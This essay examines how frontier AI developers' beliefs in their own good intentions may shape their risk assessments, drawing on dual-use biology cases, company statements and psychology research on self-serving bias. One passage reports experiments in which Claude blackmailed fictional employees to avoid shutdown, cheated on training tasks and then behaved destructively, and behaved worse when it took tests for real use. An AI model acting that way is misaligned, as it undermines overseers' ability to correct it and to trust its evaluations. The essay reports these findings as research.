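# How AI developers' belief in their own good intentions affects their judgment of risk

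## Dual-use research, frontier AI and the steps of risk assessment

People who develop a powerful technology are usually the first to judge its risks. They know the work best, they choose which dangers to examine, and often nobody else sees the results until a paper or product is ready. Many developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) believe that they mean well, that they are more careful than their rivals and that their work will do great good. These beliefs may affect which hazards they find, whether they accept outside review and what rules they write for themselves.

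AI companies have faced this problem for only a few years, but biologists have faced a version of it for more than two decades, because research on disease can also help someone cause disease. The biologists' record is the main point of comparison.

### Research that can help and harm

Dual-use research is research done for good ends whose results somebody could also use to cause harm. Almost any knowledge loosely fits that description, so specialists speak of "dual-use research of concern" when misuse could be catastrophic (Rappert and Selgelid, 2013, *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*). In a questionnaire for American life scientists, the National Academies' *Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* described such research as "intended only for beneficial purposes" but open to misapplication. Because good intentions are part of the definition, researchers cannot tell whether a project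 is dual-use by examining their own motives.

The standard example of dual-use research comes from Canberra, where Ron Jackson, a virologist, and Ian Ramshaw, an immunologist, wanted to control pests with a virus that would make mice infertile. Each of Australia's periodic mouse plagues costs the grain industry roughly $75 million, according to The Atlantic Monthly's *Designer Bugs* (2002). The two worked with mousepox, which does not harm people. They tested a version genetically changed to make the contraceptive more effective, and it killed many of the mice, including some with natural resistance to the disease and, in a later test, some that had been vaccinated. "What have we created here?" Ramshaw asked. Mousepox is closely related to smallpox, against which vaccination is the main defence, so the researchers saw at once how a hostile reader might use their result.

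A biosafety committee at the research institution and the Australian government's Genetic Manipulation Advisory Committee had reviewed the plan beforehand. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*, the researchers told both committees that the altered virus might kill mice, but that they thought this unlikely. By Jackson's account, neither committee raised anything beyond routine containment, so neither discussed what another person might do with the finding. Before publishing, Jackson and Ramshaw consulted colleagues and two eminent smallpox experts, who saw no reason to suppress the result. The Australian government did not object, and the *Journal of Virology* printed the paper in February 2001.

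It is debatable whether anyone made a mistake. The National Academies report *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* later defended both the experiment and its publication. The aims were desirable, similar findings were already in print, and the paper alerted other scientists to a danger that might also arise by chance. The case is poor evidence of recklessness, but better evidence that a project with worthwhile aims, formal review and honest consultation can still produce something that alarms the researchers themselves.

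### Why biologists' attitudes became a subject of study

Later in 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American senators and media figures. The letters infected 22 people, five of whom died (Evans 2015, *Dual-use decision making*). They also revived press interest in the mousepox paper. *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the US government's statements that the attacker was probably a US-based microbiologist raised doubts about whether scientists could be trusted. If the attacker was a scientist, the good character of the profession as a whole was less reassuring than before.

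*Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), often called the Fink report after the chair of its committee, the geneticist Gerald Fink, set the terms of the debate that followed. Physicists had worked on government weapons programmes since at least the Second World War, whereas few American biologists of the time knew much about their country's past biological weapons programme. The committee found that awareness of possible misuse varied widely among researchers. It identified seven classes of experiments that informed reviewers should discuss before anyone carried them out or published them in full. These were experiments that would:

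- make a vaccine ineffective
- give a microbe resistance to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
- make a microbe more virulent, or a harmless one harmful
- make a microbe spread more easily
- change which species it can infect
- help it to escape diagnosis or detection
- turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

Every class on the list describes what an experiment would bring about, and none mentions the researcher's purpose. The mousepox result would have fallen into the class on vaccines, which covered both human and animal vaccines. Under the proposed system, though, scientists would first state on a form whether, "in their judgment", a project belonged to one of the classes, and a local biosafety committee would then examine the question. For publications, the National Academies committee recommended self-governance, in which a profession writes and applies its own rules, as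 biologists had begun to do for gene splicing at the 1975 Asilomar meeting.

Such an arrangement can work only if practising biologists notice the problem and care about it, so social scientists had a reason to ask them whether they did. *Codes of Conduct for the Life Sciences* (Dando and Rappert, 2005), for example, describes seminars the two organised at 25 mostly British universities after early interviews found little awareness of dual use.

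### Who builds frontier AI and who assesses it

What counts as frontier AI changes as the technology improves. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it by capability, without a fixed threshold for a model's size or training, and includes specialised models and systems built on top of them. As of late 2026, a few companies build the leading general-purpose models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in the United States and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Their products are dual-use in much the same sense as the biologists' results, because a model that finds flaws in software can help people repair those flaws or exploit them.

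These companies largely assess their own models. They run most of the tests, and many have written safety frameworks, which are published rules that set safeguards according to a model's capabilities. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds only limited evidence that such risk management works in practice.

Governments have begun to require more openness. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that California's SB 53 obliges frontier developers to share their governance and risk mitigation practices, and that the European Union's AI Act requires documentation and transparency. Under disclosure rules, however, companies still produce most of the information themselves, and many states are poorly placed to check it. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries and found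 that most were stronger on institutions than on technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

### Three beliefs

Developers' favourable beliefs about themselves are easy to run together, but they have different contents.

The *intention belief* is the belief that "we mean well". Tony Peacock, who headed the pest-control division where Jackson worked, expressed such a belief when he told The Atlantic Monthly that "we're working on industry's behalf".

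The *benefit belief* is "our work will do great good". The same project was based on such a belief, that a contraceptive virus would spare farmers heavy losses and might even lead to a way to control rats, which destroyed up to a fifth of the world's rice crop each year.

The *comparison belief* is "we are more careful, or more trustworthy, than others who would do this work". Staff at an AI company hold it if they think their rivals would release the same model after less testing.

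Any of these can be true while the others are false. Jackson and Ramshaw meant well, but the benefit of their work remained uncertain, since an earlier version of their virus had sterilised 70 per cent of the females in one strain of mouse and failed in two others. A company that cares only about profit may test more thoroughly than its idealistic rivals because it fears lawsuits, and may sell a drug that saves many lives. A laboratory can also be the most careful in its field and still not be careful enough, because the danger depends on its absolute level of care.

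Developers' belief in their own good intentions can also mislead them when it is true, if they infer too much from it. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people outside a laboratory could put its results to harmful use, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so that year is then about 1 in 100. If the developer is perfectly trustworthy, that removes only one person from a pool of 1,001 possible misusers and barely changes the total risk, so the developer's trustworthiness is almost no evidence about how large that risk is.

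The philosopher Douglas (2014) makes a similar point on ethical grounds in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*. Arms manufacturers sometimes argue that they need not consider how customers might misuse weapons, because they do not intend the misuse. Douglas grants that not intending a use may weaken the duty to consider it, but notes that most people think the duty still holds in at least some cases. He sees no obvious reason to treat scientific knowledge differently, because it is also a tool with good and bad uses.

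### Where a belief could enter a risk assessment

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the international standard ISO 31000 and distinguishes planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. This section uses a simpler sequence, in which the developer lists hazards, estimates how likely and how harmful each one is, weighs the total risk against the benefits, decides whether to go ahead, and has someone check the work. Developers' beliefs about themselves could affect every step, but evidence is needed to show whether they do.

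**Listing hazards.** Hazard identification means listing what could go wrong, who or what could cause it, and who would be hurt. Assessors often work through structured "what if" questions and record their answers and assumptions in a register. Before starting, they must decide which uses of the technology to consider. Ziosi and colleagues argue that assessors of frontier AI must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses, and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Developers' belief in their own good intentions could contribute to that gap, because people focused on the purpose of their work may not ask how else it could be used. The gap could also have other causes, such as immature methods for anticipating misuse. If assessors leave a hazard off the list, they won't estimate its risk or plan a safeguard against it.

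**Estimating likelihood and harm.** According to Evans, risk in debates about dual-use research usually means the probability of an outcome multiplied by its severity. A 1 in 100 chance per year of an event that would kill 10,000 people counts as 100 expected deaths a year. If assessors put the chance at 1 in 1,000 because they are confident that their safeguards are better than anyone else's, the figure drops to 10, although the danger itself has not changed. Older industries can check such estimates against long accident records. Frontier AI has a short and unrepresentative record of incidents, and many of its safeguards have almost no record, so the estimates depend more on the assessor's judgment.

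**Weighing against benefits.** Some AI companies consider expected benefits alongside risks in their safety frameworks. A developer's belief that its work is beneficial enters openly and legitimately at this step, since the developer has to weigh benefits. The difficulty is judging how large those benefits are. Evans argues that people tend to overvalue goods that are close and personally meaningful to them, such as a scientist's own enjoyment of research, compared with goods that come later and go to strangers. Evans concludes that leaving such decisions to scientists alone, or to any other single group, would probably skew them.

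**Deciding.** Some industries set a numerical limit on risk. American aviation authorities, for example, hold that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Frontier AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, applying certain safeguards once a model can do a certain dangerous thing. These thresholds are a proxy for risk and don't define how much risk is acceptable.

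Many companies also judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline, and some use their competitors' models as the baseline. This choice fits easily with a comparison belief. Ziosi and colleagues warn that each new model may then seem to add little risk while the total rises unnoticed.

**Having it checked.** Outside review is examination by people the developer does not employ or direct. Developers who are sure of their motives might see it as a formality or an insult, and those who think they are the most careful in their field might doubt that a reviewer has anything to add. Either attitude could lead them to give reviewers less access. Even so, review does not guarantee that risks are caught. Both mousepox committees had the proposal to review, and a reviewer with the same training and assumptions as the researcher may miss the same things.

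### What researchers have measured

Testing these possibilities would require knowing what developers believe about themselves, and few researchers have asked them directly. Most have measured awareness, attitudes and views of benefit. The survey in *Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* covered the perceived risk of bioterrorism, changes that scientists had made to their research, and the policies they would support. Dando and Rappert inferred their participants' views of the danger from recorded discussions. In AI, the OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* draws on voluntary reports in which 20 organisations describe their own practices.

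These measures are indirect at best. A biologist may report that a project has no potential for misuse because they trust their own motives, because they have never heard of the issue, or because the project has no such potential.

There are three possible explanations for this record. The first is that good intentions make developers better judges of risk, because people who care about harm look harder for it. The second is that belief in one's own good intentions distorts judgment, because people who are sure of themselves stop looking for harm or excuse what they find. The third is that incentives and institutions matter more than beliefs, so developers of any character would act in much the same way under the same competition, funding, laws and powers of reviewers.

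## The view that good intentions make developers better judges of risk

The most favourable view of developers' belief in their own good intentions is that it is often true and helps them judge risk. People who want a technology to do good have a reason to look for its dangers, and building it puts them in a good position to find them. If they are also ahead of their rivals, they can set an example for the rest of the field. Leaders of AI companies have defended versions of this view, as have people who try to interest biologists in preventing misuse of their research. Its best-known defenders in AI do not claim that good intentions are enough, and some campaign for binding laws.

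### How AI companies describe their purpose

OpenAI expressed a belief in its own good intentions early on. In filings from 2016 and 2017 that Fortune (2026) reviewed, it described its goal as benefiting humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", using the legal term for a duty to put someone else's interests before one's own. It also promised to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders, which implies that it expected some.

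OpenAI's Charter contains no clear claim that OpenAI is more trustworthy than its rivals. OpenAI argued that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would not achieve enough. That argument is about influence, not the character of rivals. OpenAI also promised to stop competing with another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence (highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work) first.

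Anthropic has relied on comparison more openly. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) warned that too much caution could leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. In *Claude's Constitution*, a document Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) explain why the company builds what it considers potentially one of the most dangerous technologies in history. They call the decision "a calculated bet" and argue that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. The "if" clause is the replacement argument, that abstaining is pointless or harmful because someone else would do the same work. The claim that it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier is a comparison belief. Askell and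 colleagues also concede that a "wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

Beliefs about AI's benefits are the easiest to find. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives personal reasons for his urgency. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Altman (2026), writing for OpenAI in *Our principles*, describes "widespread flourishing at a level that is currently difficult to imagine".

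All three beliefs appear in the opening of a later essay by Anthropic's chief executive, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei recalls starting out as a biologist in the hope of treating major diseases (intention) and expects AI's benefits to be at least as great as he first imagined (benefit). He then argues that a company that builds AI carefully can make the total risk lower than it would be if the company did not exist. This claim is stronger than the comparison belief, because a company could be more careful than every rival and still raise the total risk by speeding up the field.

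### Caring about harm as a reason to look for it

Searching for hazards takes time, and the findings may delay a product or embarrass the company. A developer who is indifferent to harm has little reason to search more than is needed to obey the law, satisfy customers and avoid lawsuits, but one who cares about harm has a reason to continue. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's system cards, which are reports on each new model, often hundreds of pages long. He notes that staff could have spent the effort on commercial advantage instead.

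Some of the results were unflattering. In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers told Claude that it was about to be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. Models from the other major developers often did the same when Anthropic tested them. In another experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. It cheated and began to behave destructively in other ways. The researchers solved the problem by telling the model that cheating was welcome because it would help them understand the tasks.

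A third finding weakened the company's own evidence of safety. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes detect that it was being tested. When researchers altered a test model's internal workings so that it treated a test as real use, it behaved worse. Amodei acknowledges that this makes all testing before release less certain. A company that wanted only reassurance would have had little reason to run that experiment.

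These cases show that a motivated developer can find and publish awkward facts, but not how many hazards it missed or whether a less idealistic company with equally good researchers would have missed more. Anthropic's motives are also hard to separate from its interests. Amodei says many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice it was known for, so publishing bad news about its own models may help it hire.

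Caring developers should also be willing to list themselves among the hazards, and Amodei does. He ranks those who might use AI to seize power, starting with the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He warns that companies could use their products to manipulate enormous numbers of users, and writes that their governance "deserves a lot of scrutiny". The list is broader than one would expect from someone whose belief in his own good intentions had stopped him from looking for risks close to home, although he ranks three other groups above his own.

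### What insiders know

Good intentions are of little use to developers who do not understand their technology. In 2023 Anthropic argued that serious safety research requires the largest models, because some dangers may appear only in systems with near-human abilities and some safety methods work only on large models. It also argued that researchers need to see how a method's performance changes as models grow, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them are likely to produce convincing evidence. Access through a commercial interface would not be enough, it said, because some of this research involves retraining a model or examining its internal workings.

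Amodei makes a stronger claim about experience. He writes that people who do not build AI systems every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how easily a neat theoretical story can turn out to be wrong. He is referring to the story that training will inevitably lead powerful AI to seek power over people. He rejects the inevitability but accepts a weaker version, that models are unpredictable enough for some to become dangerous. Here he uses an insider's knowledge to argue that the risk is lower than some outsiders think. He may be right, but the passage shows that familiarity with a technology can make someone doubt warnings about it as well as assurances.

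In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described how doubt about a technology varies with people's distance from it. The people who produced the figures for the missiles' accuracy knew the assumptions and judgment calls behind them, and had many doubts. People who were committed to the programme but only used the figures had few. Doubt rose again among people who were alienated from the programme or committed to a rival technology. MacKenzie called the dip in doubt at middle distance the "certainty trough".

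If AI developers are the close group, the pattern supports the favourable view of them. The people who train and test the models would know best how weak some of the evidence is, and a company that listened to them would be unlikely to become overconfident. But a company's executives may be closer to MacKenzie's committed users, because they depend on the programme's success and may see test results only after other people have summarised them. If so, the most confident people in the company would decide what to release and would write its public statements, while the best-informed doubts stayed among the staff. Inside knowledge would then be a reason to trust the researchers, but not necessarily the company's official judgment of risk.

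People do not always fit into one group. Amodei helped document the scaling laws, which describe how AI systems improve regularly as developers use more computing power, and he now runs a company whose income depends on those systems. MacKenzie's pattern also describes each group's confidence, not its accuracy, so the group with the most doubts does not necessarily have the best estimate.

There is little evidence on how certain AI researchers are about AI. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) expect people closest to a technology to be less certain about it than people one step away, and recommend scepticism towards assessors with political or financial stakes. In 2024 they surveyed 4,260 people who had written AI papers. Of these, 87 per cent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57 per cent of the British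 public in a separate survey. This doesn't show that the researchers were confident, because a person can expect good results on balance and still be very unsure. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey by Bao and colleagues in which 41 per cent of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

Neither survey is a good test of the certainty trough in frontier companies. Both compared researchers with the public, but the important comparison is between researchers and their own executives. In the 2024 survey, 77 per cent of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, so most of them probably did not work on the leading models.

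### Setting an example from the front

The next argument is that a careful developer can make the rest of its industry more careful, a process Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Rivals can adopt the safety methods it publishes. Its responsible behavior attracts good staff, and rivals who want those staff have to match it. It also publishes detailed risk analyses, which help the public and lawmakers oversee the whole industry.

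When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a good practice, Amodei, its chief executive, asks them to explain that to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He also reports that rivals have adopted parts of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique of training a model with a written set of principles. If he is right, one company's good intentions improve how other companies judge risk. But the recruiting story is his own impression, and rivals may have had other reasons to change. Amodei also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the field. Total risk falls only if the spread of good practices reduces it more than the faster pace increases it, and these anecdotes are not enough to tell.

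At OpenAI, Altman gives a different account of how a leading developer learns. He defends "iterative deployment", releasing successively more capable systems so that society can get used to each one and the company can learn from its use. He traces the idea to the company's nervousness about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, and now considers that nervousness a "misplaced worry". Learning from release works well when mistakes are small enough to correct, but it is a much weaker safeguard against what Askell and colleagues call "irrecoverable mistakes". Altman writes that it is not meant to be OpenAI's only safeguard.

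Leading developers can also tell lawmakers what they have seen. Amodei (2026) explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought the dangers were real but too unclear for detailed legislation. It instead supported disclosure laws, including SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York, hoping the information would help legislators write better rules later. These two laws apply only to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, so they cover Anthropic but exempt most of its smaller competitors. This counts against the suspicion that Anthropic wanted regulation to keep newcomers out.

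By June 2026, Anthropic's CEO thought it was time for stronger rules, largely because of what the company had learned about the cybersecurity risks of its own model, Claude Mythos Preview. He proposed compulsory testing modelled on aviation, with power to block unsafe models. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that by November he also wanted compulsory risk assessments, outside evaluators inside every frontier company, and limits on how fast AI advances and how far it can be used to improve itself. This is some of the best evidence for the favourable view, because a developer learned something alarming about its product and asked for tighter control. However, a company can ask for a law without yet bearing the full burden of obeying it.

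### Responsibility before requirements

Biosecurity specialists often speak of a "culture of responsibility", in which scientists treat considering possible misuse as an ordinary part of good research, raise their worries and expect colleagues to do the same. Its main attraction is that regulations can cover only dangers somebody has already imagined, while a scientist sees an unexpected result before any committee does. The mousepox experiment gives this argument some support, because the researchers recognised the danger and the reviewing committees did not. But the researchers recognised it after the mice had died, so their sense of responsibility affected only what they did with the finding.

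In *The challenge of framing for efforts to mitigate the risks*, Husbands (2018) proposes "Responsible Science" as the basic frame for discussing dual-use research with scientists. Husbands draws on social-science research into framing, or how the description of an issue shapes people's response to it, and argues that emphasising responsibilities will work better than emphasising requirements, particularly when scientists first meet the subject. The examples include the educational work of several international scientific organisations and a dispute over research on highly pathogenic bird flu.

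A likely reason for starting this way is that scientists who first hear of dual-use research as another form to fill in may do what the form requires and think no further. Awareness among biologists was low, so getting them interested was a practical problem. But Husbands's argument is about engagement, and even thoroughly engaged scientists can misjudge a danger. The argument also allows for requirements once the conversation has begun.

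In AI, the corresponding argument is that people who write rules too early target the wrong things. Amodei points out that regulators often lack the information they need, and that people tend to understand a technology's effects only when it has become hard to control. He fears laws that impose useless tests, which he calls "safety theater". He also admits that Anthropic had the same trouble with its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which limits that had seemed important in advance later looked silly. This weakens the case against outsiders in particular. Knowledgeable, well-intentioned insiders wrote those limits and still put some of them in the wrong place, so the problem is writing specific rules early, regardless of who writes them.

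Askell and colleagues discuss whether to use rules or judgment to guide an AI model, rather than to govern a company. They generally prefer good judgment because it can cope with situations that nobody foresaw. They also note that clear rules make violations easier to detect and do not depend on the good sense of whoever follows them. They favour rules where mistakes would be very harmful, where individual judgment may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would create incentives that someone could exploit. If AI companies applied the same tests to themselves, much of their most dangerous work would fall under rules.

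Amodei now accepts much of this. "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," he wrote in the November essay, in a passage Stanton quotes. He argues that even if Anthropic and most of its competitors operated completely safely, a single unsafe company could endanger the public. This argument rests on the comparison belief, because the danger it describes comes from someone else. A company that sincerely misjudged its own risks would be another reason for outside control. The favourable view has most difficulty with that case, because the company would still have good intentions.

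### What this view predicts

If good intentions improve judgment, well-meaning developers should identify serious dangers in their own work early, including misuse by others, and usually before outsiders with less access do. People close to the research should also express more doubt than the managers above them. It would count against the view if sincere, well-informed researchers repeatedly saw no potential for misuse in projects where outsiders easily saw it, or if outside testers kept finding serious faults that the developers had missed.

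The four arguments have different implications for outside review. Developers who mainly want to prevent harm should welcome anyone who might notice what they have overlooked, offer access before a law requires it, and let reviewers publish unfavourable results. Developers who mainly believe that insiders know best may expect little from a reviewer, however much they care about harm. Anthropic planned in 2023 to let an independent organisation evaluate its models, and Altman writes that OpenAI deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny", so both companies have at least committed in words to welcoming outside review. How much reviewers can see, and what happens when they disagree with the company, would show whether its actions match those words.

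On this view, the rules that developers write for themselves should go beyond the law and should sometimes cost them money or slow them down. Responsible developers will also correct a rule that turns out to be badly aimed. A revision fits the view if the developer had learned something new about the hazard, but it counts against the view if the hazard was the same and the rule had become expensive or a rival had moved ahead.

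## The view that belief in one's own good intentions distorts judgment

According to the second explanation, a well-meaning company may misjudge its own risks partly because it is confident in its good intentions, even if nobody lies. Psychologists have studied five tendencies that could lead to such misjudgments. Most of their experiments used students or online volunteers, and attempts to repeat them have had mixed results. The tendencies also involve different beliefs. For example, evidence that people's hopes for a technology affect their view of its risks does not show that confidence in their own character has the same effect.

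### Hopes for a technology and estimates of its risk

Very dangerous activities usually bring some large benefit, because people would otherwise ban them. Yet people tend to rate technologies they see as highly beneficial as low in risk, and those they see as less beneficial as high in risk. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) proposes that people derive both ratings from a general good or bad feeling about the technology, a shortcut it calls the affect heuristic.

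To test it, they asked 213 students at the University of Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. The students then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Depending on their group, they read that its benefits were high, its benefits were low, its risks were high or its risks were low. The text on the high benefits of nuclear power described a nearly unlimited supply of electricity and less dependence on imported oil, with nothing about accidents or waste. Even so, students who read about high benefits gave all three technologies lower average risk ratings than before. Reading about risks also changed how students rated benefits. After they read that nuclear power had a good safety record, their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02.

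Responses varied a lot around these averages. The texts shifted the intended rating in only half of the cases. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45 per cent of the time, stayed the same 31 per cent of the time and moved in the opposite direction 23 per cent of the time. The affect heuristic therefore does not reliably predict how any one person will respond, but *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, a replication with two well-powered studies, again found a strong negative relationship between judgments of risk and benefit.

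This is the best experimental support for the idea that believing in a technology's benefits distorts risk assessment. If developers' enthusiasm has already lowered their estimate of the risks, they count the benefits twice when they weigh them against those risks. The first count is hard to see because a reader of the finished assessment cannot tell how much of the low risk figure came from evidence.

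### Most people think they are unusually moral

The intention and comparison beliefs are about the developers themselves. People typically expect to act more selflessly and generously than their peers. To test whether they overrate themselves or underrate others, Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, compared predictions with behaviour. Before a charity flower sale at Cornell University, 83 per cent of students predicted that they would buy at least one daffodil, and they expected 56 per cent of their peers to do so. Only 43 per cent bought one, so the students overestimated both their peers' generosity and their own, but their own by much more.

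People predict their peers' behaviour better than their own, according to an article in The Psychologist. If that applies to companies, outsiders may be better than a founder at predicting whether the company will keep a safety promise once it becomes expensive. The comparison is loose, though, because the students were predicting the behaviour of a crowd, not of one organisation with unusual goals.

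Rating oneself above the average person can be rational. People know more about their own conduct than about strangers', so a cautious judge would place the average person nearer the middle of the scale. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Tappin and McKay (2016) tried to separate this reasonable caution from inflation. Their main analysis covered 270 online participants, who rated themselves and the average person on 30 traits. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their own trustworthiness at 6.10 on average and the average person's at 4.30. The researchers then estimated how favourable a self-rating each participant's opinion of others could justify, based on how similar people's self-ratings actually were. Nearly all participants exceeded that estimate on moral traits, and by more than on traits such as competence or friendliness.

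The same two researchers used this measure again in *Investigating the relationship between self-perceived moral superiority and moral behavior*, and their figures show that caution explains little of the gap. For each extra point of desirability in a moral trait, participants' self-ratings rose by 0.74 points and their ratings of the average person rose by 0.19, a gap of 0.55. The self-ratings of a consistent judge with the same opinion of the average person would have risen by 0.22. Caution therefore accounts for 0.03 of the gap, and the other 0.52 is inflation.

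Tappin and McKay also had participants play games for a few cents of real money, in two studies of just over 800 people each. Those who inflated their morality most were neither more nor less trusting, trustworthy or fair than the others. An exaggerated opinion of one's own morality is therefore not a sign of bad character, at least when the stakes are this small.

If untrustworthy developers believe in their own good character almost as often as trustworthy ones do, their sincere claims to it are nearly useless as evidence. Suppose that 95 per cent of trustworthy developers and 90 per cent of untrustworthy ones believe they are more trustworthy than their rivals. An outsider who starts out thinking a developer is equally likely to be trustworthy or untrustworthy, and then hears it sincerely make this claim, should become only slightly more confident that it is trustworthy, moving from 50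 to about 51 per cent.

Moore and Small (2007) describe a pattern in which people think they are better than others at easy tasks and worse at difficult ones. Making a very capable AI model safe is difficult, so developers might be modest about their technical ability to do it. They could still think they try harder than other developers, and when developers compare themselves with each other, the comparison is often about care rather than skill.

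### Seeing bias in other people

Developers could correct for these tendencies if they noticed them, but Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, found that people notice bias much more readily in others than in themselves. They gave 24 Stanford students neutral descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a nine-point scale of susceptibility, the students gave themselves 5.31 and the average American 6.75. Stanford students might have some reason to feel more analytical than the average American, so the researchers asked 30 other students to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap was smaller, with these students giving themselves 5.05 and their classmates 5.85.

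The second group thought they were at least as prone as their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking and the planning fallacy (expecting to finish a task sooner than one does). People eventually notice these failings in themselves, for example when they miss a deadline or their hands shake, but a self-serving judgment usually produces no such evidence. A survey of 76 airport travellers fitted this explanation, since they claimed to be less susceptible than other travellers only to biases that are hard to notice in oneself. But most of those biases were also less flattering than the others, so vanity may also explain the result.

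When a model is late, everyone learns that the schedule was too optimistic, but AI developers who underestimate a risk may not find out until there is an accident. If no accident happens, they may never find out.

Telling people about a bias does not necessarily help them see it in themselves. Pronin and her colleagues asked 91 students to compare themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. The researchers then explained that most people do this, and asked how the most accurate measures available would rate them. Only 24 per cent of the 79 conceded that they had been too generous to themselves, while 63 per cent said their ratings were accurate and 13 per cent said they had been too modest. Some of them must have been right, since some students really are better than average, but they could not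 all have been.

In the last experiment, pairs of students took a bogus test of social intelligence. The researchers told one student in each pair that they had done well and the other that they had done badly, then asked both how good the test was. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student with the high score rated the test higher than their partner did. These students thought scores had influenced their partner's opinion more (4.30 on a seven-point scale) than their own (3.57). On a similar question about a "self-protective" tendency, the difference was not statistically significant.

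Developers who look for bias in their own thinking and find none have therefore learned very little, although none of this proves that a particular judgment is biased. Disagreements with outside reviewers could also go wrong, because each side will tend to see its own view as a response to the facts and the other's as a product of self-interest or ideology.

### Feeling objective

People who feel objective may also trust whatever comes to mind, including their prejudices. Uhlmann and Cohen (2007) asked some participants to rate their own objectivity before they assessed a male or female job applicant. Those participants discriminated more against women, particularly if they already held stereotypes about women or the researchers had subtly brought such stereotypes to mind. On this view, AI developers who are confident of their fairness might treat a first impression, such as "nobody would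 use our model for that", as if it were a finding.

*Age-Based Hiring Discrimination as a Function of Equity Norms and Self-Perceived Objectivity* (Lindner, Graser and Nosek, 2014) reports a larger experiment, in which 1,590 adults judged a man aged either 31 or 54 for a marketing job at a trendy company. Participants who answered no questions beforehand rated the two men about equally, at 4.00 and 4.07 on a six-point scale. Those who first answered questions about their own objectivity gave the younger man 4.23 and the older man 3.95, a difference of 0.28 standard deviations, which psychologists consider small.

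The experiment is also harder to interpret because a third group, who first answered questions about whether they were sometimes biased, favoured the younger man almost as much. Lindner and colleagues think these questions also reinforced people's sense of objectivity, because only 47 per cent agreed even slightly that they could be biased, whereas 96 per cent of those asked about objectivity agreed that they were objective. But participants who answered the objectivity questions first did not rate themselves as more objective than those who answered them afterwards. Perhaps the questions drew attention to a belief people already held, or any questions about one's own judgment have this effect. A smaller study of male students in Japan, *Effects of self-perceived objectivity on hiring decisions*, repeated one of Uhlmann and Cohen's experiments and found no significant effects.

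Lindner and colleagues also reminded some participants that the law forbids discrimination by age, sex and other characteristics. The reminder made people more favourable to all applicants but did not reduce the preference for the younger man. However, those who were reminded reported that age had mattered less to their decision. A company's statement of principles could similarly change how staff explain their decisions more than it changes the decisions.

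### Good deeds as permission for bad ones

Moral licensing is a tendency to behave worse after doing something good, as if the good deed had earned credit. In the original demonstration, participants who had chosen a Black applicant for one job were more likely to recommend a White applicant for a later one. By the same logic, an AI company that has delayed one product for safety reasons might feel entitled to take a risk with the next.

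The evidence for moral licensing is weaker than it once looked. In 2015 Blanken and colleagues combined 91 studies and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. But journals are more likely to publish positive results, which inflates such averages. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) corrected for this in two ways. One correction reduced the effect to 0.18 and the other to −0.05, which is practically zero.

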